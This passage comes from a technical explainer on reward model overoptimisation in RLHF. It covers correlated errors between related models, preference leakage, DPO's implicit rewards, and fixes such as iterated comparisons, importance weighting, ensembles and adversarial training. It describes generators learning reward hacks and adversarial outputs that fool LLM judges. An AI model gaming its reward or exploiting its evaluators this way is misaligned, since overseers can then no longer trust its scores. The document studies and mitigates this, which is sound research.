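The problem gets worse if the related reward model slightly prefers the false answer. With a score advantage of 0.1 and β = 0.05, the odds of the habitual mistake against the correct answer rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, and the mistake makes up 77% of the answers. The text would be fluent throughout. In the milder case, the KL divergence is only 0.05 nats and the average reward reaches its maximum, so the developer would not notice the problem from either number.

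How much a shared base matters depends on whether related models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using published answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. There, a shared architecture added about 8 percentage points to the agreement and a shared developer about 7.

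Models from different developers also agreed more when they were more accurate. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, where good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, or from wrong options that would mislead anyone. Even so, choosing a reward model from another family probably removes only some of the shared errors, and perhaps fewer as models improve.

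Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, connected shared errors to biased scores. They measured the similarity of two models as

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

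The researchers had nine language models judge 39 models' free-form answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For instance, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

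Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models improved more when their errors were less similar to those of the weaker models. This is their closest experiment to training a generator with a reward model, but it used supervised training rather than RL.

### Relatedness through training text

Two models can also be related because one learned from text the other wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B, an open model from another developer, on GPT-4o's answers and a second copy on Gemini's. GPT-4o and Gemini then judged the two copies against each other.

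The leakage score is how far a related judge's win rate for a model exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates, as a percentage of that average. If the average is 50%, a score of 20% means the related judge gives the model a 60% win rate and the other judge gives it 40%.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer fine-tuned from the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
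| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias score was about zero when GPT-4o and a Llama model were the two judges. Among question types, the score was lowest on those with definite answers, such as mathematics. In a later version of the test, rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not tell which responses came from their own students, but a small classifier trained to identify the student was right 82% of the time. A shared style can therefore influence a judge that shows no ability to recognise it.

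When GPT-4o and Gemini supplied only preferences between responses, and the students trained on those with DPO, the score fell to 5.2%. This setup is closer to RLHF than copying a model's text, although the students did not train against a judge's live scores. The result means that a generator and a reward model with different base models may still be related if, say, GPT-4o wrote the fine-tuning data for one and labelled the comparisons for the other.

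### Evidence from RL

The PPO comparison in RewardBench 2 favoured reward models from the generator's own lineage. It can't show whether a shared base does harm, because all its reward models shared the generator's pretraining and perhaps its blind spots.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives more direct evidence about shared errors, using a generator and a judge from different families. A Llama 3.1 8B generator was trained against a Qwen3-4B judge that reasons before scoring. The generator also earned high scores from a separate "gold-standard" judge, but by learning to write adversarial outputs, which exploit the judges' weaknesses. These outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a common chat benchmark, and misled judges as strong as GPT-4.1. The Qwen judge had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning, which could explain their shared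 weaknesses, but not the outputs' success on other benchmarks. Different lineage evidently didn't prevent the exploit, and a check by another language model didn't reveal it.

Judges can agree for reasons other than a shared base model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how language models and a cheaper, faster kind of judge from other vendors grade text against written criteria. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and their errors were correlated. The paper lists shared training, overly literal reading of the criteria, conventions the criteria leave unstated, and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data can't distinguish between them.

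A developer who chooses a related reward model may therefore get scores that are more informative about the text the generator writes, but errors that are harder to see. RL comparisons give some support for the benefit, though only within one pretrained family. The evidence for the drawback comes mainly from scoring tests. To compare the two, researchers would need to train the same generator with two reward models that differ only in their pretraining, then have people check the results for the mistakes that the generator made before RL. Until then, it is safest to pair a related reward model with an outside check, such as human review, answers that a program can verify, or an ensemble that includes reward models with different pretraining.

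## Can the generator's own probabilities serve as the reward model?

A generator's own probabilities can serve as its reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator this way. This ties the reward to the reference model as strictly as possible, because the reward formula includes the reference model's probability. Yet generators trained with DPO still overoptimise, and the rewards computed from their probabilities, called implicit rewards, usually rank reworded answers less accurately than a reward model with its own output layer does.

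### From the best generator to its reward

With ρ as the reference model, the best generator under a KL penalty, π*, satisfies the relation derived earlier:

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) + β × log Z(x).

The two models' probabilities therefore reveal the reward, except for the last term. In the earlier example with an ordinary answer, a good answer and a degenerate string, the first term gives these values at β = 0.5:

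| Response | Reference model | Best generator | Implicit reward | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 90% | 31.7% | −0.52 | 1 |
| Good answer | 10% | 26.0% | 0.48 | 2 |
| Degenerate string | 0.0001% | 42.3% | 6.48 | 8 |

For the good answer, the calculation is 0.5 × log(0.26/0.10) ≈ 0.48. Every implicit reward is 1.52 below the original reward, and 1.52 is β × log Z(x). For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so it cancels:

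r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β × log(π*(A | x) / ρ(A | x)) − β × log(π*(B | x) / ρ(B | x)).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this cancellation to do without a separate reward model. They put the log ratios of the generator in training, π, straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × log(π(chosen | x) / ρ(chosen | x)) − β × log(π(rejected | x) / ρ(rejected | x))).

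Minimising this loss is supervised training on a fixed set of comparisons, so the generator produces no text during training. Each update makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Its size is proportional to σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen), which is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal and 0.12 when the chosen response leads by 2. The language model could degenerate without this weighting. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering single questions.

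*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) also proves that, under mild assumptions, implicit rewards can represent any reward function, apart from a shift that depends only on the prompt. DPO therefore gives up no flexibility, but its implicit reward can overrate gibberish as badly as any other reward. In the table, the implicit reward exactly reproduces the gibberish string's 6-point lead over the good answer.

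### Where can the probability go?

Every generator maximises its own implicit reward minus the KL penalty. When the reward is fixed, the penalty rules out generators that drift further from the base model than their reward justifies. In DPO the reward changes with the generator, so the formula alone doesn't rule out any generator, and only the preference comparisons and the training procedure can keep the generator sensible.

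Unjudged responses can still gain probability under these comparisons, even when people's choices are consistent. For example, if people always choose response A over response B and nobody has judged response C, the probability of C can rise.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| One possible generator | 79.2% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Another possible generator | 4% | 0.04% | 96% |

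Two generators that both write A 100 times as often as B have the same DPO loss, however often each writes a third response, C, that is missing from the comparisons. This is true even if C is gibberish. The comparisons wouldn't determine C's score in a separate reward model either. But in RL, the KL penalty takes C into account as soon as the generator starts writing it, whereas DPO never samples from the generator or measures its divergence from the reference model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that direct methods therefore need comparisons with much wider coverage than RL does.

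A real network can't move probability around this freely, because all responses share the same weights. Rafailov and colleagues tested the effect of training on a very small case in their 2024 paper on direct methods. They used a recurrent network that generated sequences of three choices, each with three options. They fine-tuned it on three sequences, then trained it on a single comparison with DPO or one of two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the comparison. The preferred sequence often became less likely too, although the DPO results varied a lot between runs. The researchers deliberately chose this extreme shortage of data.

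In language models, preferred responses also tend to become less likely during DPO, but this doesn't necessarily mean the generator is getting worse. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble its own text. The average log ratio over such text is roughly −KL(ρ ‖ π), which starts at zero and becomes negative as the generator moves away from the reference model. In the 2024 experiments, quality improved at first while this average fell, then declined.

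### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

The main experiments in the 2024 paper used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Rafailov and colleagues trained each model with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. As the gap between the two implicit rewards widens, DPO's loss always falls at least a little, IPO's falls until the gap reaches a fixed target and then rises, and SLiC's stops falling once the gap is large enough. GPT-4 then compared the generators' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

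As β fell and the generators drifted further, their win rates rose and then declined. The runs with the largest KL budgets produced their best summaries after only a quarter of one pass through the comparisons, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to overoptimise almost at once. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. DPO and SLiC produced similar curves with a different model, Gemma2-2b, on Anthropic's assistant comparisons.

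Length was part of the problem, since the weaker models' implicit rewards correlated more strongly with response length. But correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

A developer could easily miss the peak. Among DPO and SLiC generators, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons and the training loss both had little if any relation to the quality of the summaries. Finding the best checkpoint therefore requires new judgements of the generator's summaries. The experiments measured win rates, not readability, so they don't show how often the later summaries were degenerate.

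### How well do implicit rewards judge new text?

A developer can also freeze a DPO-trained model and use its implicit reward to score other text. Lin and colleagues compared such models with explicit reward models, which have a separate reward layer, using three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit models were more accurate in 52% of experiments on new comparisons from the training source, and in over 90% on comparisons from other sources. The implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

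The gap carried over to training. Lin and colleagues trained a small Gemma model for two further rounds of DPO on its own new responses, using either an explicit or an implicit reward model to pick the preferred ones. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to the implicit reward model's heavier reliance on particular tokens. Suppose a reward model learns that "Yes" beats "No" and then has to rank "Certainly" against "Never". An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden representation, which is probably similar for "Yes" and "Certainly", so raising one score raises the other. An implicit reward model uses the output layer, which has separate weights for each token. If the backbone is fixed, training changes only the weights for "Yes" and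 "No". The odds of "Certainly" against "Never" remain the same as in the reference model, so the two words have equal implicit rewards. They prove that in this setting, with one-token responses, the implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% however long it trains.

This failure also offers some protection. In the same setting, a nonsense token can't rise relative to a sensible one if neither appeared in the comparisons. That protection disappears once training changes the backbone or responses share tokens, as they do in practice.

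With longer responses, raising an answer's implicit reward can even lower the reward of its paraphrase, because making one word more likely takes probability from other words that would fit in the same place. Razin and colleagues tested this by training both kinds of reward model to prefer four phrases expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement, then having them rank paraphrases. The explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly.

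The differences were smaller on realistic data. These are average accuracies for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
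| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In the third row, the implicit models are almost 10 points ahead, contrary to the general pattern. Razin and colleagues don't explain this, but they expect that factors besides token cues matter. The rows on reworded text are probably more relevant to RLHF, since RL mainly shifts the responses.

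### Why does a separate reward model help?

The advantage of a separate reward model is hard to explain in theory. Swamy and colleagues prove that if explicit and implicit reward models can represent the same reward functions, and training finds the exact optimum, RLHF and DPO produce the same generators. Both methods fit the same comparisons with the same loss, and the RL step in RLHF only converts the reward back into a generator. The separate reward model also can't add information about people's preferences, because all its information about them comes from the same comparisons or the shared starting model.

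To see where practice differs, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts by two routes that shared a starting checkpoint, the comparisons and the DPO loss. Offline DPO used the human comparisons directly. Online DPO first trained an explicit reward model on them. The generator then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked ones became a new comparison. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge:

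| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO won although it used no additional human judgements. The generator learned only from rankings, so reward variance can't explain the difference. The amount of training text can't explain it either, because nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%.

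Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. The reward model learns a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and further training only has to find a generator that scores well under that rule. DPO has to learn the generator directly, so each next-token probability must reflect how good the possible continuations are, which is much harder to learn from a judgement of the whole response.

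Several results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the generator picked the best of the generator's summaries almost as well as a reward model of the generator's size. Online training also gave almost no advantage in two tasks designed to make judging a summary as hard as writing one. When summaries had only two words, online DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the reward was ROUGE-L, measured against a hidden reference summary, online DPO lowered the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

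Razin and colleagues dispute part of this account, showing that an implicit reward model can learn to judge answers without learning to generate them. They trained reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, but never generated a correct route.

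Both explanations may be partly right, since Razin and colleagues measured how accurately reward models rank text, while the win rates measured how well generators write. The ROUGE-L result fits either explanation, because that reward counts shared words. The two-word result favours Swamy and colleagues' explanation, since the proof about token cues implies a gap even for one-token responses, but the result comes from a single small model.

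### What does the formula guarantee?

Suppose a developer freezes a DPO-trained model q and uses its implicit reward, β × log(q/ρ), to train a new generator with RL. If the KL penalty in this second stage has weight β′, the best generator is proportional to

ρ(y | x) × (q(y | x) / ρ(y | x))^(β/β′).

When β′ = β, the optimal new generator is q itself, so it is guaranteed to write gibberish exactly as often as q does. This guarantee is useful only if q rarely writes gibberish. Halving the penalty squares every ratio q/ρ, so a string that q writes once in a million responses and ρ once in a billion could then appear in up to one response in a thousand.

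Without a KL penalty, the best generator always writes the response with the largest ratio of q to ρ. Suppose ρ gives a string a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and q gives it 10⁻²⁴. Neither model would write it, but with β = 0.1 its implicit reward is 1.38. A good answer with a probability of 10% under ρ and 50% under q gets only 0.16, so the generator would learn to write the string instead. An implicit reward needs a KL penalty as much as any other reward does, even though its formula already includes the reference model.

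## How can a reward model be kept accurate as the generator changes?

The most direct way to keep a reward model accurate is to have people compare the generator's latest responses and retrain the reward model on their choices. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so researchers have also tried reweighting old comparisons, connecting the reward model to the generator or the base model, combining several reward models, and training reward models on text written to fool them. These methods mostly help with text that the old comparisons hardly cover. They do less to correct biases that the reward model learns from the comparisons themselves, such as a preference for long answers.

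### New comparisons

In iterated RLHF, developers pause RL, sample new pairs of responses from the current generator, have people choose between them, train a new reward model and start RL again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this process, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. The generator had 410 million parameters, and most of the trained reward models had 70 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and the KL penalty was close to zero (β = 0.0001).

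In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point, even when each new reward model learned only from the newest comparisons and so had no more data than the first. The source of the comparisons therefore matters as well as their number. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, although by the fourth round this gave the reward model four times as much data.

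Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores widened again at high KL divergence. New comparisons extend the range of text on which the reward model is reliable, but a generator trained for long enough still produces text outside that range.

Results also depended on where the generator started each round. Restarting from the supervised model was safest, but it discards what the generator learned in earlier rounds. When the generator continued from its last checkpoint, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to lost variety. If a generator writes nearly the same thing every time, even a perfect reward model has few better responses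 to reward. Starting from a blend of the generator's old and new weights worked better, but runs that had overoptimised badly still didn't recover.

Another risk is that the generator and the reward model drift together. In these experiments, both responses in a pair came from the same generator. If that generator has learned to open every answer with an apology, both responses contain one, so raters' choices between them can't show that people dislike it. A reward model trained only on such pairs could give the apology any score, and the generator would have no reason to drop it. Comparing a new response with one from the reference model would expose the problem.

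The risk is greater when a model supplies the labels. A method by Lang and colleagues samples several responses to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as preferred. If the generator often makes the same mistake, responses containing it could easily form the largest group. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented this method in 2025 for Reddit summaries, it won 57.1% of comparisons with the reference summaries, while ordinary PPO won 62.9%. The method's results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance, but it showed no sign of a benefit on that task.

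### Old comparisons with new weights

Off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), which Ackermann and colleagues proposed in the same work, needs no new responses or labels. It retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, but multiplies the loss for each one by an importance weight:

w = [π(A | x) × π(B | x)] / [ρ(A | x) × ρ(B | x)],

where π is the current generator and ρ is the model that wrote responses A and B. If the current generator is ten times as likely to produce a pair, that pair counts ten times as much. The weighted average over old pairs then equals the ordinary average over pairs from the current generator, at least with enough data.

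Suppose answers are short, medium or long. The reference model writes short answers 45% of the time, medium 45% and long 10%, and the generator later shifts to 5%, 45% and 50%. People prefer a medium answer to a short or long one 80% of the time and have no preference between short and long.

| Pair | Share of old comparisons | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | 40.5% | 1/9 | 4.5% |
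| Medium and long | 9% | 5 | 45% |
| Short and long | 9% | 5/9 | 5% |

The remaining pairs have two answers of the same length, so the reward model learns nothing about length from them. Suppose the reward model can only change the reward by a fixed amount for each step up in length. It adds about 0.46 per step when trained on the old comparisons, because most of them show medium beating short. With the weights, it subtracts about 0.76 per step, because most of the weight is on pairs in which medium beats long.

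More comparisons of the old kind would only confirm the figure of 0.46, and the generator that maximises this reward always writes long answers. This is the core of Ackermann and colleagues' argument that standard RLHF can miss the best generator even with unlimited comparisons and training. The argument depends on the reward model being too simple to score each length separately. A model that could do so would rank medium answers first with or without the weights.

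Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that weighting doesn't guarantee the best generator either. In the example, the best-fitting amount per step is zero whenever the generator writes short and long answers equally often. Training would then stop, no matter how many of its answers were too short or too long.

The weights also become extreme for long texts. If the generator makes each token of two 50-token responses 10% more likely, the pair's weight is about 13,800. A few comparisons can then dominate the loss. The paper's bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so if that weight rises from 1 to 100, the same guarantee requires roughly 10,000 times as many comparisons.

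To avoid this, the language experiments raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 13,800 into 1.01. With weights so close to 1, the retrained reward model may differ little from the original. But OCRM makes two other changes each time it retrains the reward model. It moves the reference for the KL penalty to the current generator, as in a reference reset, and it restarts PPO's value function. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes separately on summaries, using a generator with 1 billion parameters and a gold reward model as the judge:

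| Training | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, value function restarted | 60.0% |
| PPO, KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| OCRM, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| OCRM, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points that OCRM gained with one retraining. Each result comes from a single run, so the remaining point could easily be chance. In another test, exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend. The theory behind the weights is sound, but these experiments provide little evidence on whether the weights themselves help.

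The full OCRM method beat ordinary RL in all six combinations of model and task. With a generator of 6.9 billion parameters, it raised the win rate on summaries from 64.9% to 79.8%. It also adds little running time, taking 653 minutes in one measurement compared with 549 for PPO. Its main practical requirement is that developers know how likely each old response was under the model that wrote it, which rules out many public datasets.

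Retraining on a filtered subset of the old comparisons is a cruder version of the same idea, with every weight rounded to 0 or 1. In the example, keeping only pairs with a weight above 1 would leave the medium–long pairs as the only evidence about length. The reward model would correctly learn that long answers are worse than medium ones. But it would no longer learn that short answers are worse too, and the generator could go from writing answers that are too long to writing ones that are too short.

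Discarding comparisons also leaves less data to learn from. Wolf and colleagues got worse results when they trained on a random sample of the pooled comparisons than when they used the whole pool. A subset chosen for its relevance might do better than a random one. Filtering seems more promising against a wrong cue the developer already knows about. For example, if labellers choose the answer with a list too often, the developer can drop some of the comparisons that the list won, until lists win about half the time.

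### Using the generator's hidden states

A reward model normally sees only the generator's text. R2M (Huang et al., 2026) also gives it the hidden states from the generator's last layer, because these states carry information about quality. Huang et al. found that two responses had more similar hidden states when people had given them the same label than when the labels differed, and that this difference grew in the deeper layers.

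R2M's reward model condenses the response into a single vector, as usual. A small attention module then uses this vector to select relevant information from the generator's hidden states, and the reward layer scores a blend of this information and the vector. At the start of training, the blend contains only the reward model's vector, and the generator's share grows over time. After each update to the generator, R2M also updates the attention module and the reward layer but leaves the reward model's backbone frozen, so the extra computation is small.

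These updates use no new human labels. For each prompt, R2M treats the response its own reward model scored highest as preferred and the one it scored lowest as rejected. A second loss term widens the gaps between scores within a group of responses, because those gaps would otherwise shrink as the responses become more alike.

Huang and colleagues added R2M to RLOO, an RL algorithm that compares each response's score with the average of the others for the same prompt. With Llama 3 8B as the generator, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, was as follows:

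| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No RL | 22.9% |
| RLOO | 28.4% |
| RLOO, reward layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0% |
| RLOO with R2M | 34.5% |
| RLOO with R2M, noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |

Replacing the hidden states with noise made the result worse than plain RLOO, so the hidden states evidently contributed something. R2M also raised the win rate on Reddit summaries from 75.3% to 81.6%. Its chat responses were about 8% shorter than RLOO's, so its gains there didn't come from longer responses.

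The weak point is the labels, because if the reward model overrates some trick, the response that uses the trick becomes the preferred example and the next update strengthens the mistake. Huang and colleagues respond that random errors cancel out because they favour each of two equally good responses equally often, but a consistent preference for lists or flattery isn't random and doesn't cancel out. R2M's generators also moved further from the reference model than RLOO's did. The benchmark results suggest that this change was an improvement, but the benchmarks were judged by language models, which can have the same biases as the reward model.

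### Keeping the base model's output layer

The method in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, which keeps training the old output layer alongside the new reward layer, ties the reward model to the base model instead of the current generator. Its loss combines the two tasks:

loss = (1 − α) × ranking loss + α × text loss.

The text loss is lower when the old output layer gives the preferred responses a high probability. To keep the loss low, the backbone has to preserve the features needed for writing text, which the reward layer can also use. The paper also tested two DPO-based versions of the text loss, but this simpler one worked best when comparisons were scarce.

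The idea comes from a game between the reward model and an imaginary generator, much like the one Liu and colleagues used to justify adding a supervised loss to DPO. The practical method relaxes the game's exact link between rewards and text probabilities. The two layers share only a backbone, so any guarantee from the game no longer strictly applies.

The tests used reward models built on Gemma 2B. "Same source" means new comparisons from the training collection. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are two other collections, with different prompts and responses.

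| Comparisons | Test | Standard | Ensemble of three | Output layer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Same source | 72.1% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4% | 76.8% | 79.8% |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Same source | 68.8% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 78.7% |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 73.0% |

The gains are mostly larger on unfamiliar text, which is where they matter when the generator changes. Simply freezing the backbone did much worse, scoring 66.4% on HHH-Alignment with the larger dataset, so the pretrained features have to adapt somewhat.

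The advantage remained in training with gold labels. Under PPO, the gold score began to fall early with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with this reward model. In best-of-405 sampling with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the average gold score rose by 1.5, compared with 0.5 with the standard reward model. The method also remained effective when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels.

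This is some of the best evidence that a tie to the base model helps in its own right, because the reward models started from the same weights and were trained on the same comparisons. The tie requires only one reward model and no extra data. However, the accuracy tests used readable responses, so they don't show how the reward model would score gibberish.

### Several reward models

Ensembles score each response with several reward models and combine the results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried using the average score, the lowest score, and

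average score − λ × variance of the scores,

which lowers the reward when the models disagree. Suppose five reward models give a degenerate string scores of 8, 2, 1, 0 and −1, and a good answer scores of 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. Both average 2, so the average can't separate them. The lowest scores are −1 and 1.8. With λ = 0.5, the variance formula gives −3 for the string and 1.99 for the good answer.

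Taking the lowest score from several reward models makes sense only if the models share a zero point, which the ranking loss doesn't ensure. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss, proportional to (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))², which pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero.

Coste and colleagues built each ensemble from five reward models that started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their random seeds. A gold reward model supplied the labels, and in some experiments the researchers added noise by reversing a quarter of them. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy, but the two more cautious ways of combining them did not.

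With PPO, cautious formulas for combining the ensemble's scores reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01 stopped it. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty of β = 0.2, which also prevented much of the improvement. An ensemble therefore allows a weaker KL penalty, but some penalty is still needed.

Experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, which used human comparisons, gave less favourable results. They compared ensembles of reward models that shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members were each pretrained separately. When the reward models picked the best of several summaries, the chosen summaries beat the supervised model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble. In RL, reward hacking was also rarest with separately pretrained ensembles.

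A larger reward model trained on the same human choices scored those comparisons, so it could have shared some errors with the reward models being tested. Ratings from PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those choices, were also higher for summaries when the ensemble's members had been pretrained separately. On assistant conversations, its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble when they picked the best of 32 responses. Its ratings also showed more reward hacking in RL than the larger reward model's scores did.

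Separate pretraining helps because reward models with the same pretraining share some mistakes. When one reward model scored a response highest, others with the same pretraining also overrated it, while those with different pretraining scored it much lower. This conflicts with the argument for building a reward model from the generator's own line of models. If every member of an ensemble comes from that line, their agreement is weaker evidence that a response is good.

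Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared large errors. About 8% of the assistant responses in the human comparisons used a list format, and the rate was almost the same for preferred and rejected responses. After RL against the ensemble, roughly half of the responses used one. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. All five reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for close decisions on familiar text but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may wrongly extend the same pattern.

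*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that enlarging an ensemble of reward models brings the generator closer to the best one for the true reward if the models' errors average out to zero. If the models share a bias, the generator approaches the best one for the biased reward instead. With independent errors of standard deviation 1, averaging five reward models reduces the standard deviation to 0.45, but if all five overrate lists by 1 point, so does the average.

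Running five reward models during RL takes about five times the computation of running one. WARM, a 2024 method by Ramé and colleagues, averages the weights of several reward models so that only one network has to run. Wolf and colleagues cite evidence that WARM outperforms ordinary ensembles, but they found little difference between the two in their experiments, and neither clearly beat using only the newest reward model. Their reward models came from successive rounds and were trained on different responses, which probably made them harder to combine than models trained on the same data. Ordinary ensembles improved more than WARM when the reward models were larger, and with reward models of 160 million parameters, they came close to the results from pooling all the comparisons.

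Averaging weights generally works only for networks that started from the same weights. WARM therefore can't easily combine reward models with different pretraining, the kind of variety that helped most in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

### Training on text written to fool the reward model

Adversarial training searches for responses that a reward model overrates and then teaches it to score them lower. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do the search with RL. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking generator on the reward

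r₁(x, y) − λ × r₂(x, y),

where r₁ is the reward model under attack, r₂ is a second reward model, and λ is about 10. The formula applies only if r₁ scores the response above its average for the reference model's responses, and otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 on the first reward model and −2 on the second earns 21, while a good response that scores 2 on both earns −18. The attacker therefore learns to write text that the first model likes and the second strongly dislikes.

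The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human judges confirmed that the higher-scoring response was the worse one in 100% of pairs for a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter model. Each had a different weakness. The first gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the second accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third overrated text without punctuation.

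Adv-RM then adds about 1,000 new comparisons to the training data. In each, the preferred response is an above-average one from the reference model and the rejected response comes from the attacker, so nobody has to label them. The researchers retrain the reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeds.

In RLHF on human comparisons, the generator kept improving for two to three times as many steps with the resulting reward model as with an ordinary one. In a separate test with gold labels, the generator's best score rose only slightly. The main benefit is therefore that training can run longer without making the generator worse, which matters because a developer can't always tell when to stop. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

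Bukharin and colleagues also examined when disagreement between reward models indicates a bad response. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score on text from the reference model (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation on the attacker's text (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore useful for flagging strange text but a poor guide to quality among ordinary responses, so an ensemble that penalises disagreement throughout RL may be adding noise.

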